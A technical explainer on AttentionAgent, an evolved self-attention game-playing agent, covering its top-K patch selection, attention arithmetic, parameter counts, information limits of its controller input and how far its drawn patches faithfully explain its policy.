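# Hard top-K patch selection in evolved self-attention agents

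## The agent, the two games and the claim of self-interpretability

*Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) introduced AttentionAgent, a small neural network that plays video games from the images on the screen. At every step of a game, it scores several hundred small squares of the image, called patches, keeps the ten with the highest scores and discards the rest. A second network, with a short memory of earlier steps, then picks an action from the positions of those ten patches. Tang, Nguyen and Ha called their agents self-interpretable because anyone can draw the ten patches on the screen.

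The agent's policy is the whole mapping from screen images to actions. In AttentionAgent, the policy has two parts. A selector scores all the patches and chooses some of them, and a controller receives the selector's output and produces the action. The distinction between policy and controller matters because a statement can be true of the controller but false of the whole policy.

### Explaining a network that plays from pixels

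Most game-playing networks offer no such picture. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its policy to increase the total reward. When the policy is a deep network, training produces a large set of numerical weights, and nothing in them shows which part of the screen made the agent turn left. It may be reacting to the enemies or to the score counter in the corner, and it could get a high score either way.

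*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) reviews more than 250 papers that try to make reinforcement learning agents understandable. Post-hoc methods explain a policy after training, whatever its form. Intrinsic methods start from a policy that a person can read, such as a set of rules, a decision tree or an equation. AttentionAgent fits neither description well. Its controller is an ordinary recurrent network with about 2,500 weights and is no more readable than any other, but the design lets a person see the controller's input.

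The usual post-hoc tool for agents that play from images is the saliency map, a heat map of the screen regions that most influence the network's output. A common way to make one is to blur or paint over a small part of the image, run the network again and measure how much its output changes, repeating this across the whole screen. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 46 claims that researchers had based on such maps in 11 papers, and found that only 3 came with any further experiment. Nine of the 46 relied on maps from attention mechanisms, the family AttentionAgent belongs to, and none of those nine was backed by an experiment.

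Atrey and colleagues concluded from their own experiments that saliency maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, one agent's saliency map was bright around a tunnel through the wall of bricks, which fitted a popular story that agents learn to aim at tunnels. If that story were right, the bright region should have moved when the researchers edited the game state to shift the tunnel sideways. Instead, it grew weaker or stronger depending on where the tunnel was. In Amidar, a maze game, the map marked the displayed score as important. When the researchers froze the score, counted it down, reset it or randomised it, the agent's rewards fell by differing amounts, but the saliency on the score hardly changed. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes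 the use of saliency maps on game agents as primarily exploratory.

The method also relies on blurred or painted-over frames that the game would never produce, so the map records how the network responds to images it did not encounter in training. An explanation built into the architecture avoids this problem because the agent computes it during ordinary play.

That does not make it correct. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two qualities that are often confused. An explanation is faithful if it reports what the model's output depends on, and plausible if it looks right to a person. In their example, a judge receives a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and assumes that the explanation gives the program's actual reasons. If it doesn't, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

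Two of Jacovi and Goldberg's recommendations bear directly on AttentionAgent. The first is that human judgement cannot establish faithfulness, since anyone who could check the explanation by eye would already understand the model. The second is that inherent interpretability is "a claim until proven otherwise", so a design described as inherently interpretable has to pass the same tests as any post-hoc method. In one such test, erasure, removing the parts of the input that the explanation marks as unimportant should leave the decision unchanged, and removing the important parts should change it. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no method to pass perfectly and ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes-or-no judgement. Researchers have not settled how to measure those degrees. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation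 problem, and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) addresses the same problem for robot policies that write out their reasoning.

### The two games

CarRacing is a driving game viewed from above. Each episode, meaning one play from start to finish, has a new random track. At each step, the agent sets continuous values for steering, from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right), and for gas and brake, each from 0 to 1. Its input is a 96 by 96 pixel colour image, with a strip along the bottom that shows the car's speed, wheel sensor readings, steering position and gyroscope reading.

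The track consists of $n$ tiles. The agent gains $1000/n$ points for each tile it visits and loses 0.1 points at every step. If it visits $v$ tiles in $T$ steps, its score is

$$R = 1000\,\frac{v}{n} - 0.1\,T.$$

The *Car Racing* documentation in Gymnasium, the library that now maintains the game, gives the example of a full lap in 732 frames, which earns 1000 − 73.2 = 926.8 points. In the version that Tang and colleagues used, an episode ends when the car has visited every tile or after 1,000 steps, and the game counts as solved when an agent averages above 900 over 100 consecutive episodes. A car that misses even one tile drives on until step 1,000, loses the full 100 points for time and finishes below 900, so a few bad episodes can bring the average below the threshold.

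The second game, TakeCover, comes from ViZDoom, a research platform built on the shooter Doom. The player stands by one long wall of a rectangular room and sees it in first person. Monsters along the opposite wall throw fireballs, and more monsters appear with time, according to ViZDoom's *Default scenarios/environments*. The player cannot shoot and can only move left, move right or stay still. It earns 1 point for every step it survives. According to Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), an episode lasts at most 2,100 steps, about a minute of play, and the game counts as solved when the average survival over 100 consecutive episodes exceeds 750 steps, or about 20 seconds. Luck matters more here than in CarRacing because a fireball can approach from outside the field of view.

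### Where the design came from

The authors took their motivation from inattentional blindness, the failure to notice something in plain sight while paying attention to something else. *The Dynamic and Fragile Nature of Eyewitness Memory Formation* traces the finding to an experiment by Neisser and Becklen, who asked people to count basketball passes in a video; 79% of them missed a woman who walked through the scene with an umbrella. In a later and more famous version, the intruder was either the woman or a person in a gorilla suit, and 46% missed it. The psychologists Mack and Rock, who defined the phenomenon, even claimed that there is no conscious perception without attention. The web edition of *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* presents the agent as a simulation of this idea. The authors reasoned that an agent that cannot take in distractions might also cope better when the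 distractions change.

Newer evidence has weakened the psychological claim. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports five experiments with 25,000 people. In the first, 28.6% of participants denied noticing anything unusual when a red line appeared beside the figure they were judging. When asked to guess which side the line had been on, 63.6% of these people answered correctly, compared with the 50% expected by chance, so they had evidently taken in some information about it. AttentionAgent arguably resembles this newer picture more than the older one, because its selector processes every discarded patch and only its controller is cut off from them.

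The engineering came from Ha and Schmidhuber's world models, in which a large network compressed each frame into 32 numbers, a second network predicted how those numbers would change, and a very small controller turned the results into actions. In CarRacing, the compressing network had more than four million parameters and the controller had 867. The controller was small enough to train without gradients, the derivatives that most learning methods use to adjust each weight. Ha and Schmidhuber instead used CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a search method that needs only the scores of candidate controllers and works well up to a few thousand parameters.

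Turning the 32 numbers back into an image gives a person some idea of what such a controller receives. But the compressing network learned to reproduce whole frames, including grass and walls, without any information about rewards, so its code does not necessarily favour what matters for driving. AttentionAgent keeps the small evolved controller but selects patches of each frame instead of compressing the whole frame.

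Earlier game agents also used this kind of selection, in two forms. Soft attention passes on a weighted mixture of all inputs, while hard attention passes on some inputs and drops the rest. Sorokin, Seleznev and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Attention Recurrent Q-Network*, built both into an agent for Atari games that divided its processed image into 49 regions. The soft version fed a weighted sum of all 49 to the next stage, while the hard version fed it a single region drawn at random with learned probabilities. The hard version was difficult to train. It needed its own learning rule and started from the trained soft agent's weights, but in the submarine game Seaquest it still scored 3,005 against the soft agent's 7,263 and never learned that the submarine has to surface to survive.

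Hard attention's difficulties came partly from random sampling. *Learning to predict where to look in interactive environments* (2016) treats this randomness as part of what hard attention is. AttentionAgent shows that hard attention can be deterministic, since its selector sorts the patches by score and keeps the top K. Sorting and discarding patches is still a poor fit for gradient methods, which is one reason AttentionAgent is trained with CMA-ES.

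The closest soft-attention counterpart is the agent of Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*. It converts each frame into a grid of 27 by 20 positions, each holding a list of features $V_{i,j}$. A recurrent network issues four queries, and each query assigns the positions weights $A_{i,j}$ that add up to 1. The answer to a query is the weighted sum

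$$a = \sum_{i,j} A_{i,j}\,V_{i,j}.$$

The weights come from a softmax, whose outputs are always above zero, so every position contributes at least a little to the answer, even where the attention map is dark. Mott and colleagues tested how much this matters by setting every weight below a tenth of the largest one to zero. Performance did not degrade in the four games they tried. They also inserted a fish into the Seaquest image at a place and time where none had appeared in training, and the agent attended to it and fired at it. This is better support than most saliency claims have had, though Mott and colleagues cautioned that the maps may not fully explain a decision.

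The attention map in Mott's agent is also blurred because the network mixes neighbouring pixels and earlier frames into each grid position before the attention step. A bright spot on the map therefore does not show exactly which pixels the agent used. AttentionAgent avoids this problem by cutting its patches from the raw image, but its selector gets no signal from its controller and ranks the patches on the current image alone. In Mott's agent, the queries depend on what the recurrent network remembers. When the researchers removed that influence, the median score on seven games fell from 541% of the human level to about 275%.

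### The agent in outline, and the claim

AttentionAgent first resizes the screen to 96 by 96 pixels, then slides a 7-by-7 window across it in steps of 4 pixels, which yields a 23-by-23 grid of 529 overlapping patches. The selector compares the patches by self-attention, in which each patch distributes a total weight of 1 among all the patches. The sum of the weights a patch receives is its patch importance. Top-K selection then keeps the K patches of highest importance, where K = 10 in the original agent. The controller, a recurrent network of 16 units, receives only the row and column of each selected patch's centre, 20 numbers in all, and produces the action. The entire agent has 3,667 parameters, and CMA-ES evolves the selector and the controller together.

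Tang and colleagues write in their abstract that by limiting access to a small fraction of the visual input, they show that the agents' "policies are directly interpretable in pixel space". In *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, a post on Google's research blog, Tang and Ha (2020) make the stronger claim that the agent "makes decisions solely on these patches, ignoring the rest". They add that most of the selections agree with human intuition, which by Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction is evidence only of plausibility.

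The stronger wording is right that nothing from a discarded patch reaches the controller directly, but it overstates what the controller receives, because the contents of the ten chosen patches do not reach it either. It is less clear whether the wording holds for the policy as a whole, because the selector reads all 529 patches to rank them, and every patch contributes to the ranking. A change in a patch that never makes the top ten could in principle alter which patches do, and so alter the action. Experiments would be needed to show whether this happens often enough to matter.

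The drawing might also highlight patches that don't affect the action, because the controller may have learned to ignore half of the ten shown. The controller also has a memory, so an action may depend on patches from earlier frames that the current drawing leaves out.

Whether the drawing is faithful is a separate question from how well the agent chooses its patches. The drawing may be perfectly faithful even when the agent fixes on the wrong part of a changed scene and drives off the road. Some later agents pass richer information to the controller and others never discard any input, so a property established for the 2020 design does not automatically carry over to them.

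## How the agent scores every patch

The selector's calculation involves little more than multiplying and adding, so a reader can follow one frame through it by hand.

### From pixels to patches

Each pixel of the resized frame has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and the agent divides them all by 255 so that they lie between 0 and 1. With an image side of $L = 96$ pixels, a window of $M = 7$ and a step, or stride, of $S = 4$, the window fits along each side

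$$\left\lfloor \frac{L-M}{S} + 1 \right\rfloor = \lfloor 23.25 \rfloor = 23$$

times, hence the 529 patches. A patch holds 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers. The agent writes these out as one row, and the 529 rows together form a matrix $X$.

Because the window is wider than the stride, adjacent patches share a strip three pixels wide. Away from the edges, a pixel belongs to one, two or four patches, depending on where it falls in the grid, and the frame's 27,648 colour values become 77,763 entries in $X$. Because the number of patches per side is rounded down to 23, the last window stops one pixel short of the edge, and the rightmost column and bottom row of the image belong to no patch. These 191 pixels are the only ones in the resized image that can never influence the policy, though this hardly matters in play.

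The selector compares every patch with every other, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of patches. The 529 patches require 279,841 comparisons. Using the image's 9,216 individual pixels instead would give a finer picture but require about 85 million.

Choromanski, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unlocking Pixels for Reinforcement Learning via Implicit Attention*, found a more efficient way to compute such scores, which let them try smaller patches. One task was to steer a simulated four-legged robot around walls using a 32 by 32 pixel camera image. The highest reward was 8.0 with single pixels, and between 6.3 and 7.6 with patches 4, 8 or 16 pixels wide. A 16-pixel patch covers a quarter of that image, which is enough to find the general direction but too coarse to trace the edge of an obstacle. At each of the three larger sizes, non-overlapping patches did better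 than patches that overlapped by half. The paper reports only the maximum reward for each setting, so the smaller gaps may be noise, but nothing here suggests that 7-pixel overlapping windows are the best choice. Tang and colleagues say only that a simple sliding window was sufficient for their two games.

### The attention formula

For every patch, the selector computes two short lists of $d = 4$ numbers each, called the key and the query. Each of these numbers is a weighted sum of the patch's 147 colour values. The weights work like a small 7-by-7 colour template, and the sum is large when the patch matches the template. The four key templates form a 147-by-4 matrix $W_k$, the four query templates form a matrix $W_q$ of the same shape, and all 529 patches share them. With $d_{in} = 147$, the attention matrix is

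$$A = \operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(XW_k)(XW_q)^{\mathsf T}}{\sqrt{d_{in}}}\right).$$

The product inside the brackets pairs every key with every query. The softmax then works along each row, raising $e$ to the power of every entry and dividing by the row's total. If $k_i$ is the key of patch $i$ and $q_j$ the query of patch $j$, this gives

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(k_i \cdot q_j/\sqrt{d_{in}})}{\sum_{l}\exp(k_i \cdot q_l/\sqrt{d_{in}})}.$$

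All entries are positive and each row adds up to 1. Tang and colleagues describe the result as a vote: row $i$ records how patch $i$ divides its one vote, part of which it can give to itself, and column $j$ records what patch $j$ receives. The column's total is the patch importance:

$$s_j = \sum_i A_{ij}.$$

In every frame, 529 patches share 529 votes, so the average importance is always 1. An importance of 3 means three times the average for that frame. It does not measure how much the patch matters to the game in absolute terms.

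AttentionAgent swaps the usual roles of keys and queries. *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (Pinto, 2025) gives the standard formula for comparison, in which the rows of the attention matrix correspond to queries and the columns to keys. In AttentionAgent, a patch's key determines how it votes, and its query determines the votes it receives. Evolution finds both the key and query matrices from scratch, so the swap doesn't affect what the agent can learn. The standard formula also divides by the square root of the key's length, which would be $\sqrt{4} = 2$ here, whereas Tang and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{147}$, or about 12.1. For the same weights, the larger divisor makes the votes more even.

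A standard Transformer, the architecture behind most language models, computes a third list for each input, called the value. It then replaces each input with a weighted average of all the values, taking the weights from that input's row of the attention matrix $A$. AttentionAgent computes no values and uses $A$ only to get the column totals.

It also omits multiple heads, which are several attention matrices computed side by side from separate weights, and positional encoding, which would add information about each patch's location. Tang and colleagues could simplify the design this way because it did not have to work with gradient-based training.

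### A vote among four patches

Suppose an image has only four patches, and each key and query is a single number instead of four. Let the keys be (1, −1, 1, 0) and the queries (2, −2, 0, 0), and ignore the division by $\sqrt{d_{in}}$ for now.

The first patch has key 1, so its products with the four queries are 2, −2, 0 and 0. Raising $e$ to these powers gives 7.389, 0.135, 1 and 1, which add up to 9.524. Dividing each value by that total gives the first row of the table, and the other rows are calculated in the same way.

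| | For patch 1 | For patch 2 | For patch 3 | For patch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote of patch 1 | 0.776 | 0.014 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Vote of patch 2 | 0.014 | 0.776 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Vote of patch 3 | 0.776 | 0.014 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Vote of patch 4 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| **Importance** | **1.816** | **1.054** | **0.565** | **0.565** |

The first patch scores highest because it gets most of its own vote and most of the third patch's vote. The second patch's score comes almost entirely from its own vote. The fourth patch has a key of 0, so its products are all 0 and its vote splits evenly.

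Restoring the divisor changes the order of the patches as well as the numbers. With every product divided by $\sqrt{147}$, the importances become 1.046, 0.964, 0.995 and 0.995, and the second patch drops from second place to last. A patch that receives nearly all of one vote can outrank patches that receive a little of every vote, but only when the votes are sharp rather than almost even. The divisor does not determine which kind of votes the real agent produces, because evolution can make the weights in $W_k$ and $W_q$ large enough to offset it.

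### What a score depends on

The patch importance can be rewritten in a way that shows where each patch comes in. If $c_i$ stands for 1 divided by the total of row $i$, then

$$s_j = \sum_i c_i \exp(k_i \cdot q_j/\sqrt{d_{in}}).$$

The keys $k_i$ and the factors $c_i$ are the same for every patch $j$ being scored. So within a frame, importance is a fixed function of a patch's query, and all the patches in the frame determine that function. The same patch can score differently in another frame because the other patches are different. In the example, if the third patch's key were −1 instead of 1, the first and second patches would swap scores, even though neither had changed and the third would not be selected in either case.

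Choromanski and colleagues use almost the same structure to reduce computation. They write the scores as a row of ones multiplied by the attention matrix, then approximate the matrix as a product of two thin ones. Multiplying the row of ones by the first thin matrix gives a single vector that sums the contributions of all the patches. The program can then rank the patches by comparing each one with that vector, without building the full matrix, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of patches instead of its square. This allowed them to process 240 by 320 pixel images in patches 2 pixels wide, which makes 19,200 patches and would require a full matrix of about 369 million entries. Their scores differ slightly from AttentionAgent's because they don't divide each row by its total, so some patches can contribute more than one vote.

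The formula does not use a patch's position. Shuffling the 529 rows of $X$ would shuffle the scores in the same way without changing their values. A fireball on the left of the screen therefore gets the same score as an identical one on the right, provided the rest of the frame contains the same patches.

In practice this independence is only approximate. An object that shifts by exactly 4 pixels is divided into patches the same way as before, but one that shifts by 1 or 2 pixels is divided differently, so its patches can score differently. Content can also indicate location. The instrument strip in CarRacing is always at the bottom, so a template that matches its coloured bars will in effect favour the bottom of the screen.

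Other agents of this kind use position directly in their scoring. Choromanski and colleagues add a positional encoding to every patch before computing keys and queries. Pinto scores irregular image regions instead of square patches and describes each with 11 numbers, including the two coordinates of its centre. With either method, the same object can score high in one place and low in another.

Pinto also points out that plain weighted sums cannot pick out middling values, such as grey between black and white. The formula for $s_j$ shows why. Exponential curves and their sums bend upwards, so the height halfway between two points is at most the average of the heights at those points. A patch that is the exact average of two others in the frame can therefore never outscore both. In the four-patch example, the third and fourth patches have queries halfway between those of the first two, and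 they score lowest.

The selector can still find a grey road on green grass despite this restriction, because a template can measure greenness, which puts the road at one end of the scale. The restriction would be a problem in a scene where the important object fell in the middle of every scale. Pinto removes it by adding a learned step before and after the weighted sums, which adds 15 parameters.

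### Ties

Two identical patches have identical queries, so their scores are equal. Different patches also tie if their queries are equal. In the example, the third and fourth patches have different keys and votes, but they tie because both queries are 0.

Video games contain large areas of flat colour. In CarRacing, any two patches that fall wholly within the same shade of grass hold the same 147 numbers, so their scores tie. Ties far from the cutoff do no harm. But if a tie spans tenth place, the sorting routine has to keep some of the equal patches and drop the others, with nothing in their content to guide the choice.

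Tang and colleagues sort the patches with argsort, a common routine that returns the positions of values in sorted order. According to the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, its *torch.argsort* doesn't guarantee the order of equal values by default. A slower, stable option keeps them in their original order. If the list runs through the image row by row from the top left, that option would favour patches nearer the top, so position would affect the selection. Rounding errors may also separate scores that are mathematically equal. A drawing of the selected patches doesn't show how ties were broken. It can highlight one square of grass and omit an identical one, and a viewer might look for a meaningful difference between them.

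### 1,184 parameters and the idea of indirect encoding

The printed attention formula omits the bias, a constant added to the weighted sum for each key and query number, but the parameter count includes it. With its biases, each of the two matrices has 147 × 4 + 4 = 592 parameters, so the selector has 1,184. An independent re-implementation by kachayev, *car-racing-attention-agent*, uses the same layers.

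Four of the 1,184 parameters, the constants added to the queries, have no effect. They add the same amount to every product in a row, and the softmax cancels it. The constants in the keys do have an effect, because they push the votes of all patches in the same direction. If they were large enough to outweigh everything else, all patches would vote alike, and which of two patches ranked higher would depend on those two alone. So how much the other patches influence the ranking depends on the evolved weights as well as the architecture.

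kachayev tried a selector without any constants, on the hypothesis that it would be more robust, and also cut the keys and queries from four numbers to two. That left 588 parameters. With the controller fixed at the weights that Tang and colleagues had evolved, the best candidate scored about 845 in CarRacing after ten rounds of evolution. The score comes from the ordinary game, so it does not test robustness, but it does suggest that a selector can manage with half the parameters when it has a good controller to work with.

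Tang and colleagues relate the small parameter count to indirect encoding, in which a small set of rules generates a much larger network. By analogy with biology, the rules are called the genotype and the network is called the phenotype. Most training methods instead search for the value of each weight separately, which researchers who evolve neural networks call direct encoding. Indirect encoding makes the search easier because there are fewer numbers to find, but it can reach only networks that the rules can produce.

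On this view, $W_k$ and $W_q$ are a genotype and the attention matrix is the phenotype. The 1,184 parameters generate 279,841 entries, or about 236 each. Tang and colleagues start from the matrix $XX^{\mathsf T}$, which contains the product of every pair of patches and nothing learned. They describe its entries as large when two inputs agree, which suits it to learning associations, and they see $W_k$ and $W_q$ as adapting it to the task. "Agree" is a loose description, because colour values lie between 0 and 1 and so no patch has a larger product with a given patch than a pure white one does. Without the learned matrices, the votes would tend to go to the brightest patches.

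HyperNEAT is the best-known indirect encoding and the one Tang and colleagues use as a reference point. It evolves a small network that takes the positions of two neurons in a larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Stanley, D'Ambrosio and Gauci (2009) used it in *A Hypercube-Based Encoding* to produce networks with over eight million connections. The same small network can also generate the connections for a network with more inputs and outputs, without further evolution.

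AttentionAgent's selector could also score the patches of a larger image with the same 1,184 parameters, but a 7-pixel window would then cover a smaller part of each object, and the templates might no longer match.

The two methods are otherwise nearly opposite. HyperNEAT generates each connection weight from the fixed positions of two neurons, in order to exploit the geometry of a task. AttentionAgent computes each entry in its attention matrix from the contents of two patches, regardless of their positions, and it computes a new matrix for every frame.

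Tang and colleagues acknowledge this second difference by calling self-attention a *dynamic* indirect encoding. They compare it to hypernetworks, in which one network generates another's weights and can change them as the input changes. In *HyperNetworks* (2016), Ha, Dai and Le had already likened the generating network to a genotype and noted the resemblance to HyperNEAT, though they trained their networks with gradients.

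A further difference, which is harder to accommodate, is that signals pass through the network whose weights HyperNEAT generates, but not through AttentionAgent's attention matrix. In a Transformer, the attention matrix does a similar job to HyperNEAT's weights when it mixes the values. AttentionAgent uses its matrix only to produce 529 totals, and uses only the order of those totals. Since Choromanski and colleagues can rank patches without building the matrix, it looks more like an intermediate step in a calculation than a network that the parameters encode. Its entries are also far from independent. Before the softmax, each is the dot product of two lists of four numbers, so the table of 279,841 products has a rank of at most 4.

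The selector has few enough parameters for CMA-ES to optimise, but attention is only partly responsible for this. Tang and colleagues state that the number of parameters grows only with $d$, treating $d_{in}$ as a constant that is 3 for individual colour pixels. For their patches $d_{in}$ is 147, and nearly all of the 1,184 parameters are used to reduce those 147 numbers to four. Pinto's selector reduces 11 numbers per region to two and needs 63 parameters.

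## What passes to the controller

The selector computes 529 scores for each frame, which the agent uses only to rank the patches. The controller receives the screen positions of the top ten patches but none of the scores.

### The cut and the lookup

In the four-patch example, top-K selection with K = 2 would keep the first and second patches. It would keep the same two even if the second had beaten the third by only a thousandth of a vote, because selection discards the size of the lead.

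The cut also returns K patches whether or not the frame contains K things worth selecting. When no fireball is in view in TakeCover, the controller receives ten patches of wall, floor or status panel, and nothing marks them as filler. Pinto suspects that a similar problem held back one version of the region-selecting agent, whose controller had to learn to ignore pieces of wall selected when no projectiles were on screen.

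For each surviving patch, the agent looks up a feature $f(k)$, where $k$ is the patch's number in the grid. Tang and colleagues give three examples of what $f(k)$ could return: the row and column of the patch's centre, a histogram of the patch's colours, or the output of a stack of convolutional layers (small image filters, either learned or fixed) applied to the region around the patch. They used only the row and column, for simplicity.

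The controller receives the positions of the selected patches but no pixel values. A patch in grid row $a$ and column $b$, counting from 0, has its centre at pixel row $4a+3$ and pixel column $4b+3$. The agent divides both by the largest possible value to get two numbers between 0 and 1. A fireball and a piece of bare wall at the same place on the screen would give the controller the same two numbers.

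The ten patches contain 1,470 colour values. Passing them all to a controller of the same size would take 94,080 input weights, far too many for CMA-ES, whereas the 20 coordinates take only 1,280. A histogram with eight bins per patch would be feasible, at 5,120 weights, but would more than double the size of the agent.

Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of feature also affects how much a drawing of the patches can explain. They point out that convolutional layers with a wide enough field of view could supply information about the whole image, in which case the controller would receive information from outside the ten squares in the drawing. When the features are centre positions, the squares mark the limits of what the controller receives, at least for the current frame.

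Choromanski and colleagues' selector ranks patches in much the same way, but it passes on each selected patch's value vector, a set of numbers computed for that patch, instead of its location. In one version, the next stage receives only the selected vectors. In another, it receives the full list with the unselected entries masked, so each vector's place in the list also indicates where its patch was. A later navigation agent, in *Towards self-attention based visual navigation in the real world* (2022), keeps the original design and passes on only locations.

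### From twenty numbers to an action

The controller is an LSTM (long short-term memory), a common type of recurrent network, with 16 units. Each unit stores a cell value $c$ and produces an output $h$, and both carry over to the next step. Call the list of 20 coordinates $x_t$. At every step, the network computes four lists of 16 numbers, each with its own weights, in the form

$$\text{squash}(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b),$$

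where $W$ is a 16-by-20 matrix, $U$ is 16 by 16 and $b$ holds constants. Three of the lists are gates, with values squashed between 0 and 1. The fourth, $n$, proposes new contents between −1 and 1. The network then updates each unit by

$$c_t = G^{\text{keep}} c_{t-1} + G^{\text{in}}\, n, \qquad h_t = G^{\text{out}} \tanh(c_t).$$

A unit whose keep gate is near 1 and whose input gate is near 0 holds its value for many steps. A final layer turns the 16 outputs into three numbers. In kachayev's re-implementation, a tanh function squashes these between −1 and 1, which is the right range for steering, but gas and brake need values from 0 to 1. Pinto also gives three outputs for TakeCover, which matches the three possible moves in that task.

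The published parameter count can be checked from these shapes:

| Part | Calculation | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Selector, keys and queries | 2 × (147 × 4 + 4) | 1,184 |
| LSTM weights | 4 × 16 × (20 + 16) | 2,304 |
| LSTM constants | 4 × 16 × 2 | 128 |
| Output layer | 16 × 3 + 3 | 51 |
| **Total** | | **3,667** |

Tang and colleagues list 2,483 parameters for the LSTM, including the output layer. Pinto counts them separately, with 2,432 for the LSTM and 51 for the output layer, and kachayev's program prints the same total of 3,667 for the whole agent. These counts require two bias terms for each of the LSTM's 64 gate and content values, as in PyTorch's standard LSTM. Only the sum of each pair matters, so 64 of the parameters are redundant.

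### What the memory adds

A single frame, or a list of positions taken from it, shows where a fireball is but not which way it is flying. Earlier Atari agents addressed this by giving the controller several recent frames at once. Tang and colleagues rejected that approach because the useful stretch of time differs from game to game. They point to earlier work in which recurrent controllers with only 6 to 18 neurons played several Atari games well. Tang and Ha compare the LSTM controller to a baseball batter, who has to follow the ball over time to predict where it will be.

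In CarRacing, the controller's memory may also have to make up for information that the cut removes. The strip at the bottom of the screen shows the car's speed, but the controller cannot read it. It can infer the speed only from changes in the selected positions, because the road shifts between frames or a selected patch happens to follow the end of the speed bar.

kachayev tried simpler controllers in CarRacing, keeping the selector that Tang and colleagues had evolved. A network without recurrence that received the positions from two successive frames (the program's default) reached about 801 points after 37 rounds of evolution. A plain recurrent network with no gates and only 659 parameters, including its output layer, reached 848 after 43 rounds and 890 after 111. A new LSTM of the original size stood at 888 after 179 rounds and seemed to be stuck. These are scores from single training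 runs, so the differences between them mean little, but the LSTM's gates do not appear to be essential for driving. It is harder to tell how much memory itself contributes, because none of these controllers worked from one frame alone.

Memory can also produce behaviour that depends little on the patches. In TakeCover, Pinto's agent ignored the fireballs, tracked the rightmost monster and moved left and right in a steady rhythm. This works because the monsters aim at the player's current position, so a player who keeps moving has usually moved away by the time a fireball lands. The agent's score was not significantly different from that of a retrained AttentionAgent. Pinto suggests that AttentionAgent's LSTM might also rely on rhythmic movement and ignore the fireball coordinates it receives.

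Similar scores are weak evidence of similar strategies, since agents that play quite differently can survive equally long. A direct test would be to feed AttentionAgent's controller frozen or scrambled fireball positions during play and see whether the agent survives for less time. If it didn't, the controller would not be using those positions.

### The size of the channel

Ten patches of 49 pixels cover at most 490 of the image's 9,216 pixels, or about 5%. They cover less when they overlap, and ten patches in a compact block cover only 253 pixels. These figures describe the patches as drawn on the image, but the controller receives no pixels. A better measure of what it receives is the number of different messages the selector can send.

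There are about $4.3 \times 10^{20}$ ways to choose 10 patches from 529. A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, so the choice carries at most

$$\log_2 \binom{529}{10} \approx 69 \text{ bits}.$$

If the order of the ten counts as well, the limit rises to

$$\log_2 (529 \times 528 \times \cdots \times 520) \approx 90 \text{ bits}.$$

The resized frame contains 27,648 colour values of 8 bits each, or 221,184 bits, about 2,400 times as much as even the ordered list. All three figures are upper bounds. Game frames are mostly flat colour and would compress well. The selected patches tend to cluster in the same few places, so a typical selection carries far fewer than 69 bits.

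Counting the coordinates directly gives nearly the same answer, at most 90.5 bits, because each of the 20 coordinates can take only 23 values. The small difference arises because the same patch cannot appear twice in the list. The 32 numbers that Ha and Schmidhuber's compressing network passed on could vary continuously, so the two designs differ much more in how much information they can pass on than the counts of 20 and 32 suggest.

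The grid also limits precision. Positions change in steps of 4 pixels, so the selected patch may stay the same when an object moves by a pixel or two, and the controller then receives no sign of the movement.

The 5% and 69-bit figures apply only to the controller's input. Any part of the frame can still affect the selection, because the selector reads every patch.

### How positions alone can be enough

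Tang and colleagues were surprised that the agent could play from patch positions alone. They attribute this to the selector, the cut and the controller evolving together as one system. The selector's templates determine what kind of patch gets through, and the controller's weights adapt to that kind. If the selected patches nearly always lie on the edge of the road, the controller can locate the edge from their positions without seeing the edge itself.

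Pinto calls this an implicit agreement between the two parts and notes that it breaks down if the selector sometimes picks grass and sometimes track, because the coordinates alone do not identify which one it picked. The ambiguity is resolved if one kind of thing always appears in the same part of the screen, like the instrument strip at the bottom, or if each kind always takes the same place in the ranking.

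In TakeCover, AttentionAgent selects patches on fireballs, walls and the status panel. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller uses the panel patches, especially those on the portrait in the middle, as anchors for estimating its distance from the fireballs. But the panel never moves, so its coordinates are the same in every frame, and a constant in the controller could serve the same purpose. Whether a panel patch makes the top ten does vary, depending on how many patches elsewhere outscore it. A panel patch might therefore be more useful as a sign that little is happening on the rest of the screen.

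The controller can also use the selected patches in a way that a viewer would not expect. Tang and colleagues evolved an agent on a version of CarRacing with random noise in place of the grass. The white squares that mark its selected patches covered only noise, never the road, yet the agent still got around the track. Tang and Ha report that it seemed to locate the lane from the number of selected patches on the left and right of the screen.

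kachayev also kept the original controller fixed and used CMA-ES to evolve a new selector, which scored 876 in CarRacing after 10 rounds and 903 after 20. In the reverse case, described above, a new LSTM with the original selector was still at 888 after 179 rounds. The new selector may have needed fewer rounds partly because the selector has fewer than half as many parameters as the controller.

Even random selectors did fairly well with the finished controller. In the run with the reduced selector of 588 parameters, the best candidate in the first round scored 736, before evolution had improved the selector. A CarRacing frame contains few kinds of thing, mainly road, grass, kerb markings and instruments, so a random colour template has a reasonable chance of favouring one that suits the controller. This makes the good performance from positions alone less surprising, but it also means the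 result may not extend to richer scenes. Tang and colleagues write that patch locations may be inadequate for more complicated tasks.

### Rank order as a second signal

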